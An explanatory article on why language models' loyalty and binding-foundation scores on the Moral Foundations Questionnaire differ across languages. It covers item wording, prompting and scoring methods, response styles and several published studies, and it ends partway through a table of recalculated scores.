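# Why a language model's loyalty and binding-foundation scores change with the language of the questionnaire

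## What do loyalty and binding-foundation scores measure, and how is a language model given one?

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is a psychological survey that measures how much weight a person gives to each of a few moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Researchers have also given it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes in several languages. The same model often scores differently when it answers the same items in English and then in Arabic or Chinese. This difference is called a cross-lingual shift. Some possible reasons for these shifts lie in the questionnaire's items and in how the answers are scored.

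### The theory and its two groups of foundations

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004, holds that human moral judgement rests on a small set of distinct intuitions. Older theories had looked for one principle, such as avoiding harm. On this view, the intuitions are available everywhere, but cultures differ in how far they develop each one and what rules they build on it. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) give an example from India in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. Among Brahmins, it is immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because doing so breaks rules about the pollution that death brings, which the theory classifies under purity. In Western countries, the same haircut is not generally considered immoral.

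Moral foundations theory originally had five foundations. Care and fairness, which the theorists call the individualizing foundations, protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity, the binding foundations, hold groups together. Atari and colleagues define loyalty as intuitions about cooperating with one's own group and competing with outsiders. Authority covers deference to legitimate authorities and the defence of traditions, both of which people value as sources of stability. Purity concerns avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination. In the United States, conservatives tend to score higher than liberals on all three binding foundations.

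The evidence for the split into two groups comes largely from North American and English-speaking respondents, and the split is seldom found elsewhere. Atari and colleagues tested which foundations cluster together, meaning that people who score high on one also score high on the others. In 262,629 sets of US answers to the older questionnaire, care and fairness formed one cluster, almost unconnected to the other three foundations. They then gave the newer questionnaire to people in 19 other countries and found two clusters only in Ireland, New Zealand and Peru. The Peruvian clusters did not match the theory's two groups, since equality clustered with purity. In the other 16 countries, all the foundations formed a single cluster. "Binding" is therefore a convenient label for three scores, but outside the US there is little reason to expect those three to rise and fall together while the rest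 stay the same.

### Two versions of the questionnaire

The original form, MFQ-1, is the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008). *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) presents the evidence for it. MFQ-1 has 30 scored items, six for each of the five foundations, in two formats. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their judgements of right and wrong, such as whether someone "showed a lack of loyalty", from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second part, they rate their agreement with statements, also from 0 to 5. Two unscored items, including one about whether someone "was good at math", catch respondents who are not paying attention.

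The form adds up the six answers for each foundation to give a total between 0 and 30. Other researchers divide that total by six to get a score between 0 and 5. *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action*, a protocol for a study of charitable giving, specifies this method. According to the form, politically moderate Americans average 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity, compared with 20.2 for care and 20.5 for fairness. Divided by six, the loyalty average is about 2.7 and the care average is about 3.4.

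MFQ-2 is the 2023 revision by Atari and colleagues. It has 36 items and six foundations, because the team split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit or contribution). They started with 116 candidate statements and narrowed them in stages by testing them on people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, then tested the remaining 50 in 19 more countries. They also dropped the relevance format, which had lowered the internal consistency of the scales and confused some researchers. Every item is now a statement, and respondents rate how well it describes them or their opinions, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). Each foundation's score is the mean of the answers to its six items.

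Scores from MFQ-1 and MFQ-2 are hard to compare because the scales differ. A score of 3 is the midpoint of the MFQ-2 scale but is above the MFQ-1 midpoint of 2.5. The items also differ, considerably so for loyalty.

### The loyalty and authority items

The table lists the six MFQ-2 loyalty items and their loadings in Atari and colleagues' 19-country sample. A loading shows how closely answers to an item follow the factor common to the loyalty items, with the factors for the other foundations held fixed. A loading near 1 means the answers follow that factor very closely, and one near 0 means they hardly follow it at all.

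| Item | What a high answer endorses | Group concerned | Loading on loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | teaching children to be "loyal to their country" | country | 0.78 |
| 10 | being upset at people with "no loyalty to their country" | country | 0.83 |
| 22 | defending one's country "if called upon" | country | 0.70 |
| 16 | loving one's "own community" | community | 0.37 |
| 28 | pride when a community member wins internationally | community | 0.27 |
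| 34 | the view that a sports team's strength comes from its members' loyalty | sports team | 0.10 |

In people, the MFQ-2 loyalty score mostly measures patriotism. The sports-team item fits the scale poorly, loading more strongly on authority (0.36) than on loyalty, and no item concerns family or friends. The loyalty items in MFQ-1 are broader. Two concern one's country, and the others concern betraying one's group, a lack of loyalty in general, standing by relatives who have done wrong, and being a team player. When two studies report different loyalty results for similar models, the version of the questionnaire is one of the first things to check.

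The scoring rule gives all six items equal weight, regardless of their loadings, so an unusual answer to the sports-team item moves the score as far as an equally unusual answer about defending one's country.

The country items also don't name a country. A Japanese respondent will assume they are about Japan, but a language model has no nationality, so the language of the question may be its best clue to which country is meant. The model may in effect be answering about France in French and about Russia in Russian. Whether this happens has to be tested.

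The authority items cover a wider range of topics. Two state that traditions help in "keeping society orderly" and that societies should cherish their traditional values. The other four state that obedience to parents is good, that everybody needs to learn from their elders, that children should learn "respect for authority", and that "a strong leader" is good for society. The item on respect for authority has the highest loading on the authority factor (0.59), and the item on a strong leader has the lowest (0.32). Half of the items relate to family life and upbringing, so a high authority score may be weak evidence of attitudes toward governments or police. MFQ-1 included items about a soldier who obeys orders he disagrees with and about separate roles for men and women, but neither was kept.

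Purity, the third binding foundation, is weighted toward sexual morality. The items on chastity and virginity until marriage have by far the highest loadings (0.84 and 0.79), and the others cover an acquaintance's sexual fetish, foul language, natural medicines and the body as a temple.

On all 36 statements of MFQ-2, stronger endorsement gives a higher score. Atari and colleagues wrote items about both virtues and vices, so some express admiration and others disapproval, but a person who shares the disapproval still scores higher. Many questionnaires include reversed items, on which agreement lowers the score, so that a habit of agreeing cancels out. MFQ-2 has no reversed items, so a respondent who picks "describes me fairly well" for every statement without reading any of them gets a 4 on loyalty, equality, purity and every other foundation.

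### How researchers put the questionnaire to a model

A language model continues the text it is given, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave MFQ-1 to OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), Aksoy gave MFQ-2 in eight languages to four later models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Mistral NeMo with 12 billion.

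1. The researcher takes the 36 items in the chosen language. Aksoy used the official translations from the team behind MFQ-2, which lets her compare the models with people who read the same wording.
2. An instruction goes in front of the item. Aksoy's told the model to indicate how well the statement describes "you or your opinions" and to give no reasons. A machine translated the instructions, and native speakers checked them.
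3. The instruction lists the permitted answers. Aksoy gave the five verbal options of MFQ-2, which correspond to the numbers 1 to 5. Abdulhai and colleagues listed the numerical ratings of MFQ-1 together with a sample answer, and they varied the rating in the sample so that it would not pull the model toward one number.
4. The researcher repeats the question many times. Aksoy ran the whole questionnaire 100 times per language for each model. Abdulhai and colleagues asked each item 50 times and restated the instructions every time, to keep earlier answers from influencing later ones.
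5. The answers become a score. Aksoy took means. Abdulhai and colleagues kept only the most frequent answer to each item and then applied the scoring key.

The details of these steps can affect scores as much as the choice of model. Chat models tend to explain themselves, and a reply that matches none of the options is hard to score. Abdulhai and colleagues left out one GPT-3 variant because they could not make sense of its replies. Aksoy's prompt therefore told the model not to apologize or add a disclaimer, never to use certain words (including "cannot", "however" and even "it"), and not to write negative sentences about the subject of the prompt. That last rule could plausibly raise scores by discouraging the answer "Does not describe me at all". If it raises them more in one language than in another, the scores will differ for a reason unrelated to loyalty.

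For comparing languages, the mean of a model's answers across runs is a better choice than the majority answer, which can exaggerate a small change or hide it. Suppose a model answers an item with 4 in 60% of runs and with 2 in the other 40%. The mean is 3.2 and the majority answer is 4. If the split in a second language is 45% and 55%, the mean drops only to 2.9, but the majority answer drops to 2. If the model had still answered 4 in more than half of the runs, the majority answer would not have changed.

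Repeating the questionnaire makes the average scores more precise. In Aksoy's data, GPT-4o-mini's loyalty score in English was 3.92, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across 100 runs. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that mean is about 0.012, far smaller than the gaps of several tenths of a point between some of the languages. Random sampling does not explain such gaps. But 100 runs of one model are not equivalent to answers from 100 people, and repetition does not correct for differences in translation. If a translated item sounds harsher than the original, every run uses the harsher wording, and averaging does not remove its effect.

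A person's loyalty score stands for convictions that also show up elsewhere, for example in voting or religious practice. Aksoy cautions that models have no personal experience or emotion and answer from patterns in their training data. Items such as "It upsets me" have no obvious literal meaning for a chatbot. It is therefore safest to read a model's loyalty score only as a description of which options that model tends to choose when given these six statements in this format.

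### From six answers to a score

Suppose a hypothetical model's average answers to the six loyalty items, in the order of the table above, are 4, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. They add up to 23, and dividing by 6 gives a loyalty score of 3.83. The same model then answers the questionnaire in three other languages, B, C and D.

| Loyalty item | First language | Language B | Language C | Language D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
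| Children loyal to country | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Upset at disloyalty to country | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Defend country | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Love own community | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Pride in community member | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Sports team | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| **Loyalty score** | **3.83** | **3.33** | **3.33** | **3.33** |

The loyalty score falls by half a point in languages B, C and D, but the answers change differently in each. In language B the model endorses patriotism less. In language C the score on a single item drops sharply, which is a reason to check that item's translation. In language D the answer to every loyalty item is half a point lower, and we can't tell from the loyalty items alone whether the model values loyalty less in that language or gives lower answers to everything.

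Some researchers go one step further and combine the three binding foundations. The authors of *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition*, a study of people's attitudes toward other groups, averaged loyalty, authority and purity into one binding score, and care and fairness into one individualizing score. The same definition works for a model:

$$\text{binding} = \frac{\text{loyalty} + \text{authority} + \text{purity}}{3}$$

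If the invented model scores 3.67 on authority and 2.67 on purity in its first language, its binding score there is 3.39. The composite excludes proportionality, although proportionality clustered with loyalty, authority and purity in the US sample that Atari and colleagues tested with a draft of MFQ-2. The composite can hide differences between languages. If loyalty rises by half a point from one language to another, purity falls by half a point and authority stays the same, the binding score does not change.

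### What goes into an answer

A simple sum helps to keep the possible causes apart. Write $Y_{il}$ for one answer that a given model gives to item $i$ in language $l$, and let $F$ be the foundation that the item belongs to. Then

$$Y_{il} = m_i + s_l + f_{Fl} + w_{il} + e$$

The first term, $m_i$, is how strongly the model endorses the item in general, regardless of language. Most respondents endorse compassion more readily than equal incomes, and so do the models that Aksoy tested. The second term, $s_l$, is the language's effect on scale use, a tendency to choose higher or lower options whatever the statement, and is the same for all 36 items. The third, $f_{Fl}$, is the language's effect on the foundation. For the loyalty items, this is a real change in how strongly the model endorses loyalty. The fourth, $w_{il}$, is the effect of one item's translated wording in one language. The last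 term, $e$, is noise that differs from run to run.

Averaging over the six loyalty items and many runs gives the loyalty score, and subtracting the score in language $l$ from the score in language $k$ gives the shift:

$$\text{shift} = (s_k - s_l) + (f_{Lk} - f_{Ll}) + (\bar{w}_k - \bar{w}_l) + \text{a little noise}$$

$L$ is loyalty, and $\bar{w}$ is the average wording effect over its six items. The general levels cancel because the items are the same on both sides. More runs reduce the noise but don't change the other three differences.

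The sum is a simplification. The scale stops at 5, and some models reach that limit. Llama 3.1 scored 5.00 on care in French in every run, so nothing could have raised that score further. A tendency to choose extreme options also does not fit the formula well, because it raises high answers and lowers low ones. The division between $s$ and $f$ is partly a convention, since a model that endorsed all six foundations more strongly in Russian would produce the same numbers as one that merely preferred higher options in Russian.

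Even so, the formula shows that when a model's loyalty score is half a point lower in one language than in another, the difference is the sum of a change in how the model uses the scale, a change in how strongly it endorses loyalty, and chance differences in how the six sentences were translated. Only the change in endorsement is a change in values, and nobody can work out its size from the two loyalty scores alone.

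## How far do the scores move when the same questionnaire is given in another language?

A model's loyalty score can change between languages by almost half the width of the answer scale. Aksoy (2024) gave MFQ-2 to four models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 2.46 on loyalty in Spanish and 4.40 in Russian. The newer GPT-4o-mini varied much less. Only a few other studies compare languages. The clearest result in one of them is a low loyalty score in Russian, the opposite of GPT-3.5-Turbo's result.

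### Loyalty in eight languages

The four models Aksoy tested completed 3,200 questionnaires in total, with 100 runs per language. The table shows the gap between the lowest and highest loyalty scores for the two OpenAI models. The last three rows are calculated from the first two.

| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loyalty score | 2.46 (Spanish) | 3.21 |
| Highest loyalty score | 4.40 (Russian) | 3.92 (English) |
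| Gap | 1.94 | 0.71 |
| Gap as a share of the largest possible gap (4 points) | 48.5% | 17.8% |
| Fewest loyalty items that must have changed | 3 | 2 |

On the answer scale, GPT-3.5-Turbo scores about halfway between "slightly describes me" and "moderately describes me" in Spanish, and between "describes me fairly well" and "describes me extremely well" in Russian. A person whose answers changed this much would seem to have gone from lukewarm about country and community to firmly patriotic.

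The last row matters because one badly translated item is the simplest explanation for an odd score. A single item can move by at most 4 points, which changes the mean of six items by 0.67, so one mistranslated item can't explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap of 1.94. That gap is a total of 11.6 points across the six items. Three items could account for it only if each moved nearly the full length of the scale, so more than three probably moved. A translated instruction could have this effect because it precedes every item. The choice of one recurring word could too, since three of the six items are explicitly about being loyal.

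Variation among people gives a sense of how large these gaps are. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, used answers from 1,282 Norwegians to MFQ-1 (also called MFQ-30). The Norwegians' loyalty scores had a standard deviation of 4.6 on a scale from 6 to 36, or about 15% of the range. GPT-4o-mini's gap between languages is slightly larger than one of these standard deviations, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's is about three. The comparison is rough because the loyalty items and answer options differ between the two questionnaires, but it suggests that neither gap is trivial.

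Aksoy used an analysis of variance, which splits the variation in scores into an effect of language (all models score higher in some languages), an effect of the model (some models score higher in all languages) and an interaction (the effect of a language differs from model to model).

For loyalty, the interaction between model and language has to be large. GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 1.94 higher in Russian than in Spanish, but no two of GPT-4o-mini's eight loyalty scores are more than 0.71 apart. At least 1.23 points of the Russian–Spanish gap are therefore specific to GPT-3.5-Turbo. The two models also score highest in different languages, GPT-4o-mini in English and GPT-3.5-Turbo in Russian.

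The older model shows a strong effect in Russian and the newer one doesn't, though both come from OpenAI and both presumably learned from a good deal of Russian. The simplest cultural explanation, that Russian texts put more weight on loyalty and a model picks this up, doesn't easily account for this difference. Aksoy concludes that some models adapt to different cultural contexts while others have biases from their training data. That may be right, but the loyalty scores alone fit equally well with two models that handle the same Russian prompt differently.

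### Why 100 runs are not 100 respondents

Aksoy reports significant variability across languages, but with her design nearly any difference would be statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini's loyalty scores vary little between runs. If the spread in English is typical, the standard error of the difference between two languages is about 0.017. A gap of 0.05, which is too small to matter, would then be about three standard errors from zero, with a p-value of roughly 0.003. The gap of 0.71 is more than 40 standard errors from zero. With 10,000 runs per language, even a gap of 0.005 would be significant at the usual threshold.

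These p-values are correct, but they bear only on whether the gap would persist if someone ran the same model with the same prompts many more times. Andersen and Dichas explain that this isn't a very interesting question, because more runs only bring the mean closer to an average already fixed by the model's probabilities. For each item, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word or digit. Andersen and Dichas took the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6, rescaled them to add up to 1, and calculated the average answer directly. If a model gives a probability of 10% to the answer 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, its average is 4.2. Asking it the item 100 times means drawing 100 answers from those same probabilities, so their mean will be close to 4.2.

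The average of a hundred runs of GPT-3.5-Turbo in Russian is informative about the next run with that prompt, whereas the average of a hundred Russians is informative about Russians outside the sample, because the people sampled grew up in different families and have different politics and religions. Aksoy tested four models, which is too few to show that Russian raises loyalty scores in language models generally. She also used only one Russian translation, and would need several independent ones to show that the cause is something about Russian culture rather than the wording of those particular sentences.

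Repeating a questionnaire can make a score more precise, but it also doesn't show how much the score depends on the answer format. Andersen and Dichas gave six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) two versions of the Norwegian questionnaire with identically worded items. One version had 1 as the lowest answer and the other had 1 as the highest. After converting the reversed answers back, they measured how far each model's five foundation scores were from the Norwegian average, using a squared distance that accounts for how much Norwegians themselves vary. Reversing the scale reduced the distance from 5.42 to 2.80 for Google's Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. They couldn't tell which direction gave the truer profile, so they averaged the two.

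Some models may not be responding to the items at all. Andersen and Dichas checked for this with the two unscored control items in MFQ-1. About 92% of the Norwegians in the sample passed the check, and they required a model to do at least as well. Three of the six models failed, including both that specialize in Norwegian. Their answers were flat or close to the middle of the scale, which made some of their average scores look quite similar to human averages. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, passed 99% of the time with the normal scale but 30% with the reversed one, which suggests that it was responding to the position of the digits and not to the labels' meaning.

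This problem could easily create a cross-lingual shift. If a model responded to the items' content in English but defaulted to a middling answer in Farsi, its loyalty scores would differ for reasons unrelated to loyalty. MFQ-2 has no control items that would reveal this problem, because all 36 of its items count toward a foundation. The possibility deserves particular attention for Aksoy's two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo, because they are about the size of those that Andersen and Dichas tested.

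### Western and non-Western languages

Aksoy looked for a cultural pattern by dividing the eight languages into two groups and comparing each model's scores between them. One group represents WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies, which psychologists have studied most, and the other represents all other societies.

The grouping is questionable, above all because Aksoy counts Russian as a WEIRD language. Few people would call Russia a typical Western democracy. Japanese is in the non-WEIRD group, although Japan is educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and only fails the criterion of being Western. Languages also don't correspond to single societies. People speak Spanish in both Spain and Peru, and a prompt in Spanish doesn't specify which country is meant.

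With only eight languages, moving one to the other group can change the result. Aksoy counts Russian as a WEIRD language, and with that grouping GPT-3.5-Turbo scores higher on authority in the WEIRD languages. If Russian moves to the other group, the contrast reverses, with averages of about 3.27 for the WEIRD languages and 3.49 for the rest. The model's loyalty score is also higher in Russian, at 4.40, than in any other language, so much of the difference in average loyalty between the groups could come from Russian.

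The number of languages also limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. Eight languages can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so a two-sided test that treats languages as the units cannot give a p-value below 2/70, or about 0.03, even if every language in one group scores higher than every language in the other. Any p-value far below that must come from a test that treats runs as the units.

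The preprint also seems to contain a mistake in its purity comparison. Aksoy's scores for the individual languages give GPT-4o-mini an average purity score of about 3.21 in the WEIRD languages and 3.47 in the others, but the comparison of the two groups reverses these means. The t-value is negative, which fits a lower score in the WEIRD languages, so most likely the means were swapped and the test itself is fine. Aksoy published a journal version in *Natural Language Processing Journal* in September 2025, and anyone quoting the purity result should check that version against the scores for each language.

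The swapped means matter because other researchers build on the general pattern. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes Aksoy's finding as higher care, loyalty and purity scores in Western languages than in Eastern ones. It then notes a tension with separate research in which models resembled Western respondents partly because they gave low purity ratings. For GPT-4o-mini, the tension disappears once the means are in the right order, because its purity score is lower in the WEIRD languages.

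### A second study and a different result for Russian

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, also gave a moral foundations questionnaire to models in several languages. Their main subject is how models judge moral dilemmas, and the questionnaire results are in an appendix. The 2026 revision covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and uses 13 open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The team gave each model the older five-foundation questionnaire with several prompts and combined the answers into one profile per language.

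Varying the prompts is better than repeating one prompt because it averages out some of the quirks of a particular instruction. But combining 13 models can hide changes, such as when loyalty rises in one model and falls in another. Aksoy's results give good reason to expect such differences between models.

According to Farid and colleagues, care scores are relatively high in most of the languages, and the other foundations vary more:

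- In Russian, loyalty is markedly lower, and authority and purity are low as well.
- English has low loyalty and authority relative to care.
- The Chinese scores are fairly high on all five foundations.
- Hindi stands out for purity, which is high relative to its other foundations.
- Arabic and Spanish have flatter profiles.

When they grouped the languages by similarity, Russian ended up close to English, and Chinese close to Spanish.

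In Aksoy's study, GPT-3.5-Turbo's loyalty score is highest in Russian, while the combined profile of Farid and colleagues shows a conspicuously low loyalty score in that language. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because GPT-3.5-Turbo isn't among the 13 open-weight models that Farid and colleagues tested, and the loyalty items differ. Half of those in MFQ-2 are about one's country, compared with two of the six in MFQ-1. A model could endorse patriotic statements in Russian and still give low ratings to standing by relatives who have done wrong. But the results rule out any simple claim that prompting in Russian makes language models value loyalty more. The only model both teams used was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Giving it both questionnaires in Russian and English, with the same instructions, would be an easy way to find out how much of the disagreement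 comes from the items.

The Russian result is also provisional until Farid and colleagues clear up a contradiction in the revised appendix. It ends with a note that its figure and its description of each language still come from "the previous language set" and that the team has yet to redo the Arabic and Russian results. But the 2025 version had German and Urdu in place of Arabic and Russian, so a description of Russian scores can't have come from it. The description has also changed a good deal between versions. In 2025, for example, the team singled out Spanish for its appeals to group solidarity, but in the revision the Spanish profile is one of the flatter ones. Perhaps they rewrote the text and forgot to delete the note. The emphasis on purity in Hindi is somewhat more reliable because it appears in both versions, though the two analyses may share models and data.

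Farid and colleagues don't rely on these scores. In the 2025 version, they say they included the analysis for completeness, because earlier research found that models' direct answers to questionnaires are often unreliable. In the revision, they call the analysis a complementary diagnostic and warn that the answers may depend on the prompt.

Their other results support this caution. They also had the models judge dilemmas that people had written and judged separately in each language, so that translation played no part. The models' decisions in English, Spanish and Russian differed in only 9% to 13% of cases. The loyalty score is unusually low on the Russian questionnaire and the Spanish profile is flatter, yet decisions in the two languages were close. This suggests that a large difference in scores need not come with a large difference in decisions. It doesn't show that the questionnaire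 is wrong, because many of the dilemmas may have little to do with loyalty.

### Newer models in English and Chinese

Haslett and colleagues tested more models, and more recent ones. They gave MFQ-2 in English and in Chinese to ten American and ten Chinese models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. In the Chinese condition, the instructions were also in Chinese. Each model answered the questionnaire 20 times in each condition, and they averaged the answers to each item. They also varied whether the prompt described the model as coming from China, described it as coming from the United States, or named no country.

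The study compared each model's 36 answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents to test whether a model resembles Chinese people more when it answers in Chinese and Americans more when it answers in English. It first standardized the answers so that every person, and every model in each condition, had a mean of 0 and the same spread. This removes any general habit of giving high or low ratings. The similarity measure is then equivalent to a correlation, which is 1 if two respondents rank and space the items identically and 0 if their answers have no linear relationship.

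The average similarity was 0.207. Matching the language of the questionnaire to the nationality of the respondents raised it by 0.017, from roughly 0.199 to 0.216. The increase was about 0.025 when the model also came from the respondents' country and 0.009 when it came from the other country. Both increases are small, but the p-value for the overall effect is below $2 \times 10^{-16}$ because, as with the 100 runs, there are many values from few models. Pairing 1,032 people with 20 models in six conditions gives 123,840 similarity values, but these still cover only 20 models and two languages.

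The 0.017 measures how much closer a change of language brings a model to a particular group of people. A model's answers could change considerably without affecting this figure, so it isn't evidence that newer models hardly change between languages. If giving the questionnaire in Chinese moved a model's loyalty score toward that of the Chinese respondents and its equality score away from theirs by a similar amount, the overall similarity would stay about the same. The measure also covers all 36 items, of which six are about loyalty.

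Standardizing also makes it difficult to compare these results directly with Aksoy's. Her loyalty scores include any tendency to choose higher options throughout the questionnaire, while Haslett and colleagues removed that tendency before making comparisons. Subtracting each language's overall average might remove some of the 1.94-point gap between GPT-3.5-Turbo's Russian and Spanish scores.

The shifts may shrink as models improve. Haslett and colleagues cite several studies in which larger and newer models judged ethical dilemmas more consistently across languages. The gap was also smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend. An earlier paper, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), scored multilingual models on MFQ-1 items and compared them with human answers.

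There is little evidence for models released in 2026. The revised study by Farid and colleagues includes Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but only as part of the combined profile. No published study appears to give loyalty scores by language for any of this year's leading commercial models.

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight recent models answered 18 two-option dilemmas, each 40 times in the original language and again in English translation. On average, the models' choice profiles moved by about 0.20 between the two languages, and between two and six of the 18 choices flipped, depending on the model. Choices were generally more extreme in English. Despite these shifts, Anthropic's Opus models scored below its Haiku models in both languages. The dilemmas don't measure loyalty, so the results can't replace the missing questionnaire scores, but they make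 it unlikely that such shifts were limited to the models of 2023 and 2024.

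## Does loyalty itself shift, or does the model use the whole answer scale differently?

When GPT-3.5-Turbo's loyalty score drops between two languages, its other scores tend to drop too. In Aksoy's data, the model scores 1.94 points lower on loyalty in Spanish than in Russian, and its average over all six foundations is 1.52 points lower. Taking out the general level of the answers removes about two-thirds of GPT-3.5-Turbo's variation in loyalty across the eight languages, and about two-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's. The remaining variation could be a change in loyalty, but it is small enough that differences in wording might explain it.

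### Acquiescence, extreme responding and midpoint responding

Survey researchers call patterns of scale use "response styles". These include acquiescence (a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content), extreme responding (a preference for the ends of the scale), and midpoint responding (a preference for the middle).

Suppose a model's answers would average 4 on care, 3.5 on loyalty and 2 on equality if they depended only on the content of the items. Each habit changes these invented scores in its own way:

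| | Care | Loyalty | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Acquiescence (every answer half a point higher) | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Extreme responding (distances from 3 grow by half) | 4.5 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| Midpoint responding (distances from 3 shrink by half) | 3.5 | 3.25 | 2.5 |

Acquiescence and extreme responding both raise the loyalty score. Telling them apart requires a foundation that the model rates below the midpoint, which here is equality.

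Some models use less of the scale than people do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in a 68-item workplace survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees. The models' answers within one questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for the employees' answers. But this depends on the task. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how people in 90 societies rate 150 everyday scenarios. Within a society, the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than the survey averages did.

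Response styles can also produce a false match with human values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) tests an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint of the scale. Its answers reflect no opinions, yet the model appears closer to some European social groups than to others because the groups differ in how extreme their answers are.

### What reversed items would reveal

MFQ-2 has no reversed items, but a loyalty scale could include one such as "Loyalty to one's country is an outdated idea". Let $\theta$ be how strongly a respondent endorses loyalty on the 1 to 5 scale, and let $b$ be a general lean toward higher or lower options. Ignoring noise, the respondent's average answers to the ordinary and the reversed items are

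$$F = \theta + b \qquad\qquad R = 6 - \theta + b$$

The lean enters both averages with the same sign and the endorsement enters them with opposite signs, so two averages are enough to work out both:

$$\theta = 3 + \frac{F - R}{2} \qquad\qquad b = \frac{F + R}{2} - 3$$

Two models could both average 4.2 on the ordinary loyalty items but differ on the reversed ones. If the first averages 1.8 on the reversed items, its endorsement is 4.2 and it has no lean. If the second averages 4.2 on them, its endorsement is a neutral 3 and its lean is 1.2. MFQ-2 gives only the average on ordinary items, so it can't distinguish the two models.

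Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this reasoning to compare 56 models with people. They gave the models 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking. On five of the personality scales, 40% to 60% of the items are reversed. Among 20,993 people, those who rated the ordinary items higher tended to rate the reversed ones lower, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. A model that rated statements about worrying a lot highly also tended to rate statements about staying calm highly.

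If $\rho$ is this correlation, the lean accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the differences between respondents. This share is 81% to 90% for the models and 9% to 16% for people.

These percentages describe differences between models on five personality scales. They don't mean that response bias makes up 81% of a given answer, and they don't cover the 24 risk measures or show what happens when one model changes language. Meyer and colleagues varied the order of the options, whether earlier items were visible and how they extracted the answers, but they report no comparison between languages and didn't use a moral questionnaire.

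Their results are still relevant to the loyalty scores, because MFQ-2 words all six of its loyalty items in the same direction. On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' answers looked very consistent, with Cronbach's alpha (a standard measure of how strongly answers to a scale's items correlate) between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced scales, consistency fell to around zero. Consistent answers to the loyalty items are therefore weak evidence that a model has a stable attitude to loyalty.

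Some models favoured high options and others low ones, so a general tendency to please doesn't explain the lean. The ten commercial models leaned less than the open-weight ones but more than the average person. Among the open-weight models, size made little difference.

Adding reversed items to MFQ-2 would mean writing and translating new statements. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the answer options on half of the items instead, which would take less work but which nobody had yet tested. This could expose a preference for whichever option comes last, but not a preference for the words "describes me fairly well", which Aksoy's models could choose wherever they appeared in the list.

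### Recalculating the loyalty scores

Without reversed items, the other five foundations give the best available indication of a model's general lean toward high or low answers. Subtracting the model's mean over all six foundations in a language from its loyalty score in that language gives a centred loyalty score. Aksoy publishes only raw scores, so the centred scores below are calculated from her means. The first table shows the calculation for GPT-3.5-Turbo in English and Spanish.

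| | English | Spanish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.92 | 3.90 | 1.02 |
| Equality | 2.99 | 2.11 | 0.88 |
| Proportionality | 4.42 | 2.96 | 1.46 |
| Loyalty | 4.06 | 2.46 | 1.60 |
| Authority | 3.68 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| Purity | 3.18 | 2.74 | 0.44 |
| Mean of the six | 3.875 | 2.767 | 1.108 |
| **Centred loyalty** | **0.185** | **−0.307** | **0.492** |

All six scores are lower in Spanish. Loyalty falls furthest, but only 0.49 points further than the average foundation. The authority gap shrinks from 1.25 to 0.14.

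Centring slightly understates the change in loyalty, because loyalty is one of the six scores in the mean. If only loyalty changed, centring would shrink that change by a sixth. Measured against the average of the other five foundations instead, loyalty falls 0.59 points further in Spanish. Correcting for this effect makes too little difference to change the overall conclusion.

The same calculation for every language and model gives these distances between the highest and lowest scores:

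| | Loyalty, raw | Loyalty, centred | Authority, raw | Authority, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
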